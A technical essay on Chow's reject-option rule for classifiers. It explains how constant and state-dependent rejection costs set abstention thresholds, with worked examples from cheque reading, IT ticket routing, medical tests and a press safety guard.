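# When withholding an answer is dangerous: constant and state-dependent rejection costs in Chow's rule

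## Chow's rule and its constant rejection cost

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a scanned mark to a digit or a support request to a department. Ordinarily it has to answer every time, even when two classes look about equally likely. A classifier with a reject option may instead abstain, also called rejecting the input, and the answer is then replaced by something else, such as a second scan or a person's decision. Chow's rule is the standard account of when to abstain. It compares the chance that the best available answer is wrong with the cost of giving no answer, and in the rule's usual form that cost is the same for every input.

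The single number is good enough for many applications, but it may not be when withholding an answer can hurt someone. For instance, a car's vision system might correctly detect a pedestrian but withhold the detection because its confidence was slightly too low. Knowing where the number comes from helps explain what goes wrong in such cases.

The engineer C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 at the Burroughs Corporation and returned to it in 1970 at IBM. Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The first, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), addressed a problem in office automation, where a machine had to read numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques. A magnet magnetises the character, a read head turns it into an electrical signal, and a delay line samples the signal as a row of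 voltages. Worn print and electrical noise distort the voltages, so a four can resemble a nine. The machine then either names the character or rejects it, and a rejected character is rescanned or inspected by a person.

### The rule on a single input

The input (the row of voltages) is $x$, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the true class is $y$ given $x$. A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of $c$.

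Suppose the classifier answers $y$. It is wrong with probability $1 - p(y \mid x)$, and since an error costs 1, that is also its expected loss. The best it can do is name the most probable class, which brings the expected loss down to

$$e(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x).$$

The rejection cost is $c$ whatever the true class. So the classifier should reject when $e(x) > c$ and answer when $e(x) < c$; at equality the two options have the same expected loss. Choosing the option with the lower expected loss on each input also minimizes the average loss over all inputs, because that average is taken over these individual losses.

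In terms of the classifier's confidence, which is its highest class probability, the same rule is to abstain below a threshold of $1 - c$. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, already applied the threshold to confidence. As Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, with $c = 0.2$ it is enough to know that the confidence exceeds 0.8, so confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

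Here are three characters at $c = 0.1$, so that the threshold on confidence is 0.9:

| Input | Confidence | Expected loss if answered | Loss if rejected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean seven | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Answer |
| A slightly worn two | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.10 | Answer |
| A smudged four | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Reject |

The expected loss under the rule is 0.02 + 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.19, compared with 0.24 for answering all three and 0.30 for rejecting all three. The machine's reading of the smudged four was right with probability 0.85, but the rule rejected it because the 0.10 cost of a second look was lower than the 0.15 probability of error. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the rule would have kept the reading.

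### Other costs, and when the rule stops rejecting

Real costs do not come on a scale from 0 to 1. Let a correct answer cost $C_c$, an error $C_e$ and a rejection $C_r$, with $C_c < C_r < C_e$. An answer given with confidence $p$ has expected cost $p\,C_c + (1-p)\,C_e$. Setting this against $C_r$ and solving for $p$, the classifier should reject when

$$p < \frac{C_e - C_r}{C_e - C_c}.$$

When a correct answer has zero cost, the threshold is $1 - C_r/C_e$. It depends only on the ratio of the rejection cost to the error cost, so doubling both does not change any decision.

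In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026), for example, a program routes each employee IT request to one of eight departments or leaves it for a person to sort. Gupta sets the cost of a correct route at 0, human sorting at 1 and a wrong route at 5, so the break-even confidence is (5 − 1)/5 = 0.80.

Tests of language models sometimes use a scoring scheme equivalent to Chow's loss. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) analyses one in which a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and loses $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence the examiner requires. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer fall short of a perfect score by 0, 1 and 10 points respectively. Dividing these by 10 gives Chow's loss with $c = 0.1$, and in general $c = 1 - t$.

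If the rejection cost $c$ is high enough, the rule never rejects. With $K$ classes the probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$ and $e(x)$ is at most $1 - 1/K$. Once $c$ reaches $1 - 1/K$, the classifier therefore answers every input. This limit is 1/2 for two classes, 7/8 for Gupta's eight departments and 0.9 for the ten digits. Much of the literature assumes $c < 1/2$, which for two classes excludes only costs at which the rule never rejects. With more classes, rejecting some inputs can still reduce the expected loss when $c$ is between 1/2 and $1 - 1/K$. Jiang proves a matching result for classifiers that learn from a finite set of correctly labelled examples: with two classes, the option to abstain reduces the worst-case expected loss only when $t$ exceeds 1/2.

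### Trading errors against rejections

Chow's second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), examines how moving the threshold changes the rejection and error rates. Let $R$ be the share of all inputs that the classifier rejects and $E$ the share that it answers wrongly. Raising $c$ makes the classifier answer more inputs, so $R$ falls and $E$ rises. $E$ always rises by less than $R$ falls, because the classifier gets some of the newly answered inputs right.

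The rate of exchange turns out to be very simple. Lower the threshold on $e(x)$ slightly, from $c$ to $c - \Delta$. The only inputs whose treatment changes are those with an error probability between the two values. The classifier used to answer them and got about a fraction $c$ of them wrong; now it rejects them. If they make up a share $\Delta R$ of all inputs, the error rate drops by about $c\,\Delta R$. In the limit

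$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -c.$$

At a rejection cost of $c = 0.1$, ten further rejections at the margin remove one error and discard nine correct answers. Considering this tradeoff is perhaps a better way for a designer to choose $c$ than trying to intuit it directly. The curve of $E$ against $R$ is steepest at the start, where the classifier rejects its most doubtful inputs, and it flattens as rejections increase. Chow notes that this fits the practical experience that removing the last few errors takes a great many rejections.

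Adding up the small steps gives the error rate from the rejection rate alone:

$$E(c) = -\int_0^c s \, dR(s).$$

(The minus sign is there because $R$ falls as the threshold $s$ rises.) With the formula, an engineer can estimate the error rate from the machine's count of its own rejections, without having people label characters to check its readings, provided the probabilities behind the rejections are right. Chow also suggested using the trade-off curve to test a model of the noise. If the curve computed from the model disagrees with the one observed, the model is probably wrong.

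### Fixing coverage instead of a cost

The cost of a rejection is often unknown, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives this as a drawback of the cost-based approach. A designer may still know how many rejected cases the staff can handle, which is enough to set the coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier answers. The task is then to minimize errors at that coverage.

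Chow also solved this version in the 1957 paper, again with a threshold on confidence. The classifier answers the inputs with the highest confidence and rejects the rest. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, extend the result to cases where many inputs share exactly the same confidence, and the classifier may have to reject some of them at random to hit its target.

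One of Chow's examples shows that a threshold alone cannot always achieve a chosen coverage. Two classes are equally common. Measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the first class and between 0.5 and 2.5 for the second. Below 0.5 and above 1, the class is certain. In the overlap, which holds 3/8 of all inputs, the first class is twice as likely as the second, so the error probability is 1/3 throughout. A threshold below 1/3 rejects the whole overlap and makes no errors. A threshold above 1/3 rejects nothing and gets 1/8 of all inputs wrong. No threshold gives a coverage of 80 percent, so to reach it the classifier must reject a little over half of the overlap at random.

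*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes a further variant, the bounded-improvement model. It sets a minimum accuracy for the answers the classifier gives and maximises coverage subject to that minimum, rather than fixing a cost or a coverage level.

Fixing the coverage implies a rejection cost, even though nobody specifies one. If the coverage target puts the threshold at a confidence of 0.85, the classifier behaves exactly as if each rejection cost 0.15 of an error. Fixed cost and fixed coverage differ when the inputs change. Given a batch of badly printed cheques, a classifier with a fixed cost rejects more of them. One with fixed coverage makes more mistakes because it lowers its threshold, which also raises its implied rejection cost without anyone deciding to raise it. Within a batch, both apply the same cost to every rejection.

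### Calibration

So far $p(y \mid x)$ has been the true probability. A real model only estimates it, and the rule works well only if the estimate is accurate near the threshold. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. About 80 percent of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. An answer is underconfident if its stated confidence is lower than its real chance of being right, and overconfident if it is higher. Under Chow's rule, an overconfident model answers too often, and an underconfident one withholds answers that were good enough to give.

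Gupta's ticket experiment shows both overconfidence and underconfidence. Given a few worked examples, the language model GPT-4o-mini stated a confidence of 1.000 on every ticket but was right on only 45.9 percent of them. A rule based on those confidences would never have abstained. A simpler classifier, a logistic regression on word frequencies, was underconfident. Its break-even confidence should have been 0.80, but on the tickets set aside for tuning, a threshold of 0.60 had a lower average cost per ticket, 0.461 against 0.537. With these costs, the classifier must have been right on more than 80 percent of the tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.80. Applying Chow's threshold to the raw scores would have sent those tickets to a person unnecessarily. On new tickets, the 0.60 threshold reduced the average cost to 0.472, compared with 0.763 for routing everything. Wrong routes fell from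 15.3 to 3.5 percent of tickets, with roughly 30 percent left for a person.

A designer can correct the scores afterwards by using labelled cases to learn how often answers at each stated confidence are right. Gupta did this for the language models and removed at least 86 percent of their measured calibration error. But the correction cannot separate good answers from bad ones if the model's original scores did not. For GPT-4o-mini it replaced a constant 1.000 with a constant 0.480, so at a threshold of 0.80 such a model abstains on every input. A threshold chosen for a fixed coverage requires only that the scores rank inputs correctly from most to least certain, whereas one chosen for a fixed cost requires accurate scores, at least near the threshold. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) also observe in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that using a single threshold for all inputs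 assumes confidence is equally well calibrated everywhere.

### How one constant became the standard

Chow's 1957 paper starts from a full table of costs, with a row for each true character and a column for each possible decision, including rejection. Every entry can differ. In Chow's example, reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, presumably because an asterisk in the middle of an amount looks wrong and a nine does not. The cost of a rejection need not be constant either, since it may depend on which character the machine failed to read. The best machine chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost. The only constraint on the table is that, for each character, an error costs more than a rejection and a rejection costs more than a correct reading.

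The threshold on confidence is a special case that arises only when errors, rejections and correct readings each have a single fixed cost. The 1970 paper builds on that case and sets the cost of a correct reading to 0 and of an error to 1, so the rejection cost is the only free parameter.

Later work mostly kept the rejection cost constant. Shekhar and colleagues call the fixed cost the most common approach to learning with abstention, and *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) still describes it as widely studied. Hendrickx and colleagues acknowledge that the cost may vary in reality but report that it is "typically assumed to be constant in literature". A constant cost is convenient because it gives a single threshold and because the simple relation between errors and rejections depends on it. Even in the 1957 table, costs depend only on the true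 character and the decision, not on the circumstances in which a rejection happens. Costs that vary with the circumstances need a further extension of the rule.

A constant $c$ therefore assumes that the fallback, meaning whatever happens in place of the withheld answer, is always available and costs the same on every input. This is close to true for cheques. A rejected cheque goes back through the scanner or into a tray, and a clerk reads it, taking about as long for a four as for a nine. A short delay does no damage. The assumption fits IT tickets slightly less well because handling costs vary. Gupta cites an average handling cost in North America of $17.19 for a ticket that comes in by phone and $37.52 for one that an employee brings to the desk in person. Gupta presents the cost of 1 for human sorting as an illustration and tells organisations to measure their own. As with cheques, though,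 someone is available to handle the ticket, and it can wait.

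## What happens when an answer is withheld

Rejecting a cheque costs little when a clerk then reads it. If the bank instead paid out a standard amount on every cheque the machine could not read, each rejection would cost the bank any loss from paying the wrong amount. The rejection cost therefore depends on the fallback, and a designer can estimate it by working out what the fallback will do and how much harm will follow.

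Let $s$ be the operating state, meaning the conditions of the whole system at the moment of decision, such as a vehicle's speed or a patient's condition. Let $F$ be the action that the fallback ends up taking, and $L(F, y)$ the loss from that action when the true class is $y$. The rejection cost is then

$$c(x, s) = \mathbb{E}[\,L(F, Y) \mid x, s\,] + k,$$

where $k$ is overhead, such as a reviewer's time or the price of a test. Any harm done during a delay counts as part of the loss.

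Chow's rule uses a constant rejection cost, which is the special case in which withholding an answer leads to the same loss on every input. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel study a model that can pass cases to an outside decision-maker. They prove that if the decision-maker has the same loss on every case, learning when to pass is equivalent to learning with a constant rejection cost, equal to that loss plus any penalty for passing. They argue that real decision-makers rarely have a constant loss. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) lets the cost of deferring depend on the input, the true class and the expert's prediction.

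### Three kinds of fallback

The simplest fallback when no answer arrives is a default action, such as leaving a machine running or an alarm silent. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) studies systems that rank items, where abstaining can mean showing a default ranking.

When a model withholds an answer, another decision-maker may take the case. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* describes software that scores eye scans for the activity of macular degeneration. In an exploratory analysis, the software made no recommendation when the estimated probability of an injection was between 20 and 80 percent, and a person reviewed the scan. This happened in 89 of 412 examinations. The software would have misclassified 36 of those 89, so review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewers get fewer than 36 wrong, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Madras and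 colleagues imagine a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma and passes such cases to a doctor, who can run extra tests but is even worse at detecting it. The model should answer those cases itself, despite its uncertainty.

The system can also wait for more evidence. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, designs a decision rule for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The robot can carry out an instruction, refuse it or ask the person to clarify. If it asks, it must then either carry out the instruction or refuse it.

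*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a typical list of what follows an abstention: a human expert, a more powerful model or additional data collection. The list omits the default action, which is what happens if nobody has arranged anything else.

### Why an uninformed default cannot win

Suppose a system can take any action from a set $A$, such as stopping or running a machine. On input $x$, action $a$ has an expected loss of

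$$r(a \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, L(a, y).$$

A system that makes good use of its classifier takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Now let it abstain, and let the fallback be some action $d$ that is also in $A$, with no new information arriving in between. The rejection cost is

$$c(x) = r(d \mid x) + k \;\ge\; \min_{a \in A} r(a \mid x).$$

The inequality holds because $d$ is one of the actions over which the minimum is taken, and overhead is never negative. Picking $d$ at random does not help, since an average of expected losses cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Abstaining is therefore never better than the best ordinary action, and it ties only when $d$ is that action and the overhead is zero. The same argument applies in every operating state.

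To do better, the fallback must either know something the classifier does not or be able to do something outside $A$. If new evidence $z$ arrives before the final decision, the expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\min_{a \in A} r(a \mid x, z)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{a \in A} r(a \mid x),$$

because the system can now choose a different action for each possible $z$. The gap between the two sides is the value of the evidence, and waiting pays when the gap is larger than the cost of waiting.

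*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), a study of hazard warnings between vehicles, fits this account. In the study, a car that receives reports of a hazard ahead can stay undecided while it collects more. The paper compares this approach with an otherwise identical rule that forces a decision. Cars that stayed unsure and took no action missed more hazards than cars under the forced rule. The benefit of abstaining came from deferring the decision, and cars that waited and then acted on their best guess did better than cars under the forced rule. Doing nothing while unsure led to the fewest detours, and acting cautiously led to the fewest missed hazards, so the choice between them depends on how serious each mistake is.

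The proof concerns the true probabilities given everything the system has observed, so it is consistent with the fact that the crude defaults engineers often build into machines do prevent accidents. If grease covers a camera's lens, for example, an image classifier may report with great confidence that nothing is there, and shutting the machine down would be wiser than trusting that report. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term "novelty rejection" for abstaining on inputs unlike the training data, and distinguish it from abstaining when the model cannot tell the classes apart. Whatever detected the grease used information that the classifier's probabilities left out. With that information included, shutting down would already have been the best ordinary action.

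*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) sets a weaker form of this limit in its cost function. It caps the rejection cost at the average cost of calling every case normal or of calling every case an anomaly, whichever is lower. The fallback therefore can't cost more on average than always giving the same answer, but it can still cost more than answering on a particular input.

### A guard that stops a press

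Consider a camera guard on a factory press. From each image it estimates the probability $p$ that an operator's hand is under the die, and the press can either stop or run. The losses are:

| | Hand present | No hand |
|---|---|---|
| Press stops | 0 | 1 |
| Press runs | 100 | 0 |

Running has an expected loss of $100p$ and stopping has an expected loss of $1 - p$, so stopping is better once $p$ exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent. Physicians can use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the threshold as $C/(C+B)$, where $C$ is the cost of treating someone who does not have the disease and $B$ is the benefit of treating someone who does.

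Suppose, though, that the designer has set the guard to report only when it is at least 90 percent confident. Otherwise it sends nothing, and the press runs. If its probabilities are accurate, the results are as follows:

| Probability of a hand | Confidence | Guard's output | Press | Expected loss | Expected loss if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Hand | Stops | 0.05 | 0.05 |
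| 0.85 | 0.85 | None | Runs | 85 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | None | Runs | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | No hand | Runs | 5 | 0.95 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | No hand | Runs | 0.5 | 0.995 |

When the probability of a hand is 0.5, withholding an answer loses 50, while stopping the press would have lost 0.5. The 90 percent threshold also fails when the guard answers. At a probability of 0.05, the guard is confident enough to report no hand, the more likely class, but the press should stop.

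Regulations for real presses require the opposite default. eCFR's *Mechanical power presses*, the online text of the US federal rule, requires the clutch on one common type of press to release and the brake to engage when the clutch loses power. It also requires that a failure inside a hand-sensing device not prevent the press from stopping. If the imaginary guard also stopped the press when it abstained, its rejection cost would be $1 - p$, the lowest loss available for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. But a guard that abstains at a confidence of 0.85 is working as designed, so a mechanism that reacts only to faults would let the press run. To prevent this, the designer has to connect abstention to the brake.

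The row at 0.85 becomes worse if the guard is underconfident. Suppose a hand is present in 98 percent of the cases where the guard reports 0.85. Running the press then has an expected loss of 98, while stopping it has an expected loss of 0.02. If its confidence were accurate, the guard would report 0.98, which is above its threshold, and stop the press. A correct but underconfident answer can be dangerous because its confidence falls below the threshold, and a harmful fallback replaces the safe action it would have led to.

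Underconfidence that the press is empty does no harm here, because the press runs whether the guard reports no hand or gives no answer. Harm can also occur without underconfidence. The guard's probability of 0.5 was accurate, but it still incurred a loss of 50 because the fallback was the wrong action. Better calibration would help only the detections that belong above 0.9, and the rest would still get the same default.

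### Silence, a negative answer and a wrong answer

When a classifier abstains, its output is outside its set of defined answers. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) describes a tumour classifier whose defined answers are "malignant" and "benign". An abstaining classifier can also output "I do not know", which, unlike "benign", makes no claim about the tumour that could be wrong.

Abstaining can nevertheless have the same effect as a negative answer. When the press guard abstains, the press does what it would have done if the guard had reported no hand. If there is a hand, the operator is hurt as badly as if the guard had wrongly reported no hand, but an error count that covers only the guard's answers would not include the case.

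Medical researchers must decide how to count inconclusive test results. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a table with separate cells for these results, split by whether the patient had the condition. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* also recommends reporting them separately, then counting each one as a missed case if the patient had the disease and as a false alarm if not. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* likewise scores an output of "N/A" as incorrect, because a clinician cannot act on it.

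Counting every abstention as an error prevents a test from looking accurate merely because it skips the hard cases, but it gives the wrong cost for the press guard. Abstaining costs 100 when a hand is present, the same as a wrong answer, and 0 when there is no hand, the same as a correct one. Splitting abstentions by true condition separates these two cases, which a designer must do to assign a cost to each.

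### Why the highest probability is the wrong thing to threshold

The press guard's rejection cost depends on the true class. A rejection costs as much as an error for one class and as much as a correct reading for the other. This breaks Chow's condition that a rejection must always cost more than a correct reading and less than an error. Because the cost is never between the two, no confidence threshold can make rejection useful.

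Suppose the designer provides a better fallback, and an abstention now slows the press to a crawl. This costs 2 if a hand is present, for a possible bruise, and 0.1 if not, for lost production. The fallback can do something that the guard's two answers cannot, so there is now a reason to abstain. Let $r_1$ be the rejection cost with a hand present and $r_0$ the cost without one. Comparing the three expected losses shows that the guard should abstain when

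$$\frac{r_0}{r_0 + 100 - r_1} < p < \frac{1 - r_0}{1 - r_0 + r_1}.$$

These are the two thresholds of three-way decision theory, which Derner uses in Yao's form. With $r_1 = 2$ and $r_0 = 0.1$, they are about 0.001 and 0.31. The press should run below the lower threshold, stop above the upper one and crawl in between.

When the probability of a hand is 0.05, confidence in "no hand" is 0.95 and the press should crawl. When the probability is 0.4, that confidence is only 0.6 and the press should stop at once. The correct rule therefore abstains (crawls) on the more confident input and acts (stops) on the less confident one, which no single confidence threshold can do. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) likewise uses two rejection thresholds when each true class has its own rejection cost.

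With more than two classes, whether to withhold an answer also depends on the classifier's second choice. Derner sets a robot's cost of executing an ambiguous instruction at 5 and an unsafe one at 20. Asking costs 1 if the instruction was clear, nothing if it was ambiguous and 2 if it was unsafe. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability 0.9. If the only other possibility is that it is ambiguous, executing it has an expected loss of 0.5 and asking has one of 0.9, so the robot should execute. If the only other possibility is that it is unsafe, executing has an expected loss of 2 and asking has one of 1.1, so the robot should ask.

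### Does withholding cost only a further test?

Papers on abstention often assume that it has a low cost. In *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) say that a wrong diagnosis may endanger a patient, while abstaining typically requires "some additional laboratory tests". They also say that in a spoken-dialogue system, the rejection cost is limited to that of switching to a human operator. In *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022) assign rejection a fixed value whether or not the withheld prediction was correct, and set that value to zero as the baseline of using no model. A fixed value is harmless if the fallback has the same cost on every input, but on the press it would hide the difference between a loss of 50 and a loss of 85.

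The laboratory example works for a stable patient with a safe test available, if the result could change the treatment and a doctor will act on it. Even then, the test is only part of the cost. Derner shows that asking a question is the best choice exactly when the cost of the question, plus the expected loss of the decision made afterwards, is below the expected loss of the best immediate action. The cost of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction includes both parts, 1 for the question and 1 for the expected loss of the later decision. The second part corresponds to a robot that, when the person insists, carries out the unsafe instruction one time in twenty at a cost of 20.

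Some tests cannot change the decision to treat. A patient with typical angina, chest pain closely linked to exertion, has a 90 percent chance of coronary artery disease. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an abnormal exercise test raises this to 98 percent and a normal one lowers it to 76 percent. Most physicians would begin treatment at well below 76 percent, so withholding the diagnosis until the test is done would delay treatment without changing it. For a patient who starts at 30 percent, the chance becomes about 67 percent after an abnormal test or 13 percent after a normal one, so the result could easily determine whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities from this reasoning. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

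The test may also be risky. The definitive test for a clot in the lung used a contrast agent that some patients are allergic to. Many physicians said they would start treating such a patient without the test if the chance of a clot was 5 to 10 percent.

Delay can add more to the expected loss than the test itself. Suppose the probability that a hand is in the press is again 0.5, and the guard can take a second image that would show for certain whether a hand is there. Stopping immediately has an expected loss of 0.5, so perfect information can reduce the loss by at most 0.5. But the press keeps running during the delay. If this gives a hand that is present even a 1 percent chance of being crushed, the expected harm is $0.5 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.5$, which cancels the entire benefit. The federal rule bases the distance between a sensor and the die on a hand speed of 63 inches per second.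 At that speed, a hand travels 6.3 inches in a tenth of a second. There may be time for the second image early in the stroke, but not late in the stroke.

*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023), by the same three authors, gives autonomous vehicle control as a reason to build in abstention, since a wrong prediction there can threaten lives. But a moving car has no obvious equivalent of the laboratory test. Both papers first write the cost of abstaining as $c(x)$, which can vary with the input, and then assume it is constant to simplify the presentation. The guarantees in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* extend directly to costs that vary.

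## The rule when the rejection cost varies

The cost of a rejection on the press depended on how likely it was that a hand was present and on what the press would do next. Chow's rule can handle a varying cost with almost no new theory, as long as the cost is available to the classifier when it decides.

Let the cost of rejecting input $x$ be $c(x)$, and the cost of an error still be 1. Chow's proof compares answering with rejecting one input at a time, so it still holds when $c$ varies between inputs. The classifier should reject when its confidence is below $1 - c(x)$. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) state the rule in this form in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* and prove a counterpart for models that predict a number instead of a class. Under squared error loss, such a model should reject when the variance of the true value, given the input, exceeds $c(x)$.

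The cost often depends on conditions that do not appear in the input. A camera image of a hand looks the same whether the press has just started its stroke or has almost finished it. Suppose the system observes its operating state $s$ without error, and let an error cost $C_e(s)$, a rejection $C_r(s)$ and a correct answer nothing. Answering has an expected loss of $e(x,s)\,C_e(s)$, where $e(x,s)$ is the probability that the best answer is wrong given both the input and the state. The classifier should therefore reject when

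$$\max_y p(y \mid x, s) < 1 - \frac{C_r(s)}{C_e(s)}.$$

If the state carries no information about the class, the classifier's probabilities stay as they were and only the threshold moves.

The proof assumes that the decision in one case doesn't change the losses in other cases. If rejected tickets join a queue for one person to sort, each rejection makes later tickets wait longer. $C_r(s)$ must then include that extra waiting, and $s$ must include the length of the queue.

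### What moves the threshold

Gupta's ticket classifier had a threshold of 0.80, because human sorting cost 1 and a wrong route cost 5. Here is how that threshold would change in some imagined states:

| State | Human sorting | Wrong route | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Outage that doubles the cost of all delays | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Night, with nobody sorting until morning | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
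| Security breach, where a wrong route wastes vital hours | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

During the outage both costs double, so the threshold does not move. At night it falls so far that the classifier should sometimes send a ticket to a department that is probably the wrong one. In the security breach it rises. Knowing that a state is dangerous is therefore not enough to set the threshold, or even to decide which way to move it. The designer also needs to know whether the danger increases the cost of an error or the cost of a rejection by a larger factor.

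The calculation should exclude harm that will happen whatever the classifier does. If the outage costs the company 5 per ticket regardless of routing, a correct route costs 5, human sorting 6 and a wrong route 10. The general formula subtracts the cost of a correct answer, so the threshold is still (10 − 6)/(10 − 5) = 0.80. Without that subtraction, the formula would incorrectly give (10 − 6)/10 = 0.40.

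### Costs at which rejecting makes sense

With two classes and equal error costs, the classifier should never abstain in a state where the cost ratio reaches 1/2. This limit changes when the two errors have very different costs, as they do in many safety applications.

Let a miss cost $C_m$, a false alarm $C_f$ and a rejection $C_r$ whatever the true class, and let $\eta$ be the probability that the hazard is present. Answering "no hazard" has an expected loss of $\eta\,C_m$, and answering "hazard" has one of $(1-\eta)\,C_f$. The lower of the two is largest where they are equal, and rejecting can only help if it costs less than that peak. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, derives the resulting limit:

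$$C_r \le \frac{C_m C_f}{C_m + C_f}.$$

When the rejection cost $C_r$ is below the limit, the classifier should reject if $\eta$ lies between $C_r/C_m$ and $1 - C_r/C_f$.

On the press, a miss costs 100 and a needless stop costs 1, so the limit is 100/101, or about 0.99. If a miss cost 1,000, the limit would rise only to about 0.999. The press can always stop for a cost of at most 1, so a fallback that costs more than 1 is never worth having, however much a miss costs.

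A designer can also work backward from an existing rule to find the costs for which it would be optimal. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 10 percent of the cases it labels positive and 5 percent of those it labels negative, and half of the cases it rejects are positive. Both errors cost 1. Rejecting the cases it labels positive would be better if the rejection cost were below 0.10, and answering the rejected cases would be better if it were above 0.50. For someone who sees only the classifier's outputs, the rule is therefore optimal at any rejection cost from 0.10 to 0.50. If the rejection cost is 0.3 in one state and 0.6 in another, the same rule is optimal only in the first.

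### The price of using one constant

Suppose the designer ignores the state and uses a constant $c_0$ where the right cost ratio is $c(s)$, with the cost of an error at 1. The two rules differ only on inputs whose error probability $e$ lies between $c_0$ and $c(s)$. If $c(s)$ is the higher number, the classifier rejects such an input at a cost of $c(s)$ when answering would have cost $e$. If $c(s)$ is the lower one, the classifier answers at an expected cost of $e$ when rejecting would have cost $c(s)$. In both cases the excess loss is

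$$|e - c(s)|,$$

and on all other inputs it is zero. If an error costs $C_e(s)$, the excess is $C_e(s)$ times as large. The outage therefore doubles the price of a badly chosen threshold even though it leaves the right threshold where it was.

When inputs are spread evenly over the range between $c_0$ and $c(s)$, with density $f$, these excesses add up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f\,(c(s) - c_0)^2.$$

Because the gap is squared, a constant that is slightly off does little harm, while one that is far off can be very expensive.

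For example, let 95 percent of inputs be ordinary, with a rejection cost of 0.1, and 5 percent urgent, with a rejection cost of 0.4. The average rejection cost is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.115. Suppose the designer uses this average for every input and $e$ is uniform between 0 and 0.5 in both groups.

| | Ordinary inputs | Urgent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share answered with the right cost | 20% | 80% |
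| Share answered with 0.115 | 23% | 23% |
| Average loss with the right cost | 0.0900 | 0.2400 |
| Average loss with 0.115 | 0.0902 | 0.3212 |

Using a constant rejection cost barely raises the average loss on ordinary inputs, but raises it on urgent inputs by about a third, from 0.24 to 0.32. The constant makes the classifier withhold answers on a further 57 percent of urgent inputs, and about 74 percent of those answers would have been right.

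This is easy to miss in the overall average loss, which rises only from 0.0975 to 0.1018, about 4 percent. The urgent inputs account for 95 percent of the increase, though they make up only 5 percent of all inputs. Tuning the threshold on past cases would not help, because with $e$ uniform in both groups, the constant threshold with the lowest average loss is already the average of the two costs, 0.115.

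The example assumes that an urgent error costs the same as an ordinary one. If the error and rejection costs were both 20 times as high for urgent inputs, the right threshold for each group would stay the same, but the best single threshold would rise to about 0.25. That is too high for ordinary inputs and too low for urgent ones, so the overall loss would be 13 percent higher than with two thresholds.

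### One coverage target for every state

Measuring coverage would not reveal the problem. With the right cost for each group, the classifier answers 20 percent of the ordinary inputs and 80 percent of the urgent ones, which is 19 + 4 = 23 percent of all inputs. With a constant cost, it also answers 23 percent of all inputs.

At 23 percent coverage, the rule with two thresholds gets 7.6 percent of its answers wrong, and the rule with one threshold gets 5.8 percent wrong. A designer who wanted the fewest errors at that coverage would therefore pick the rule with one threshold, which has the higher total loss. The error rate among the answers is a poor basis for this choice because it leaves out the cost of the rejections. The rule with two thresholds makes more errors because it answers urgent inputs where a doubtful answer is better than none.

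*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the same result holds for any distribution of inputs. Minimizing the error at a given coverage, or maximizing coverage at a given error rate, leads to a single threshold on the expected loss of answering. If every error counts as 1, a single threshold implies the same cost ratio in all states.

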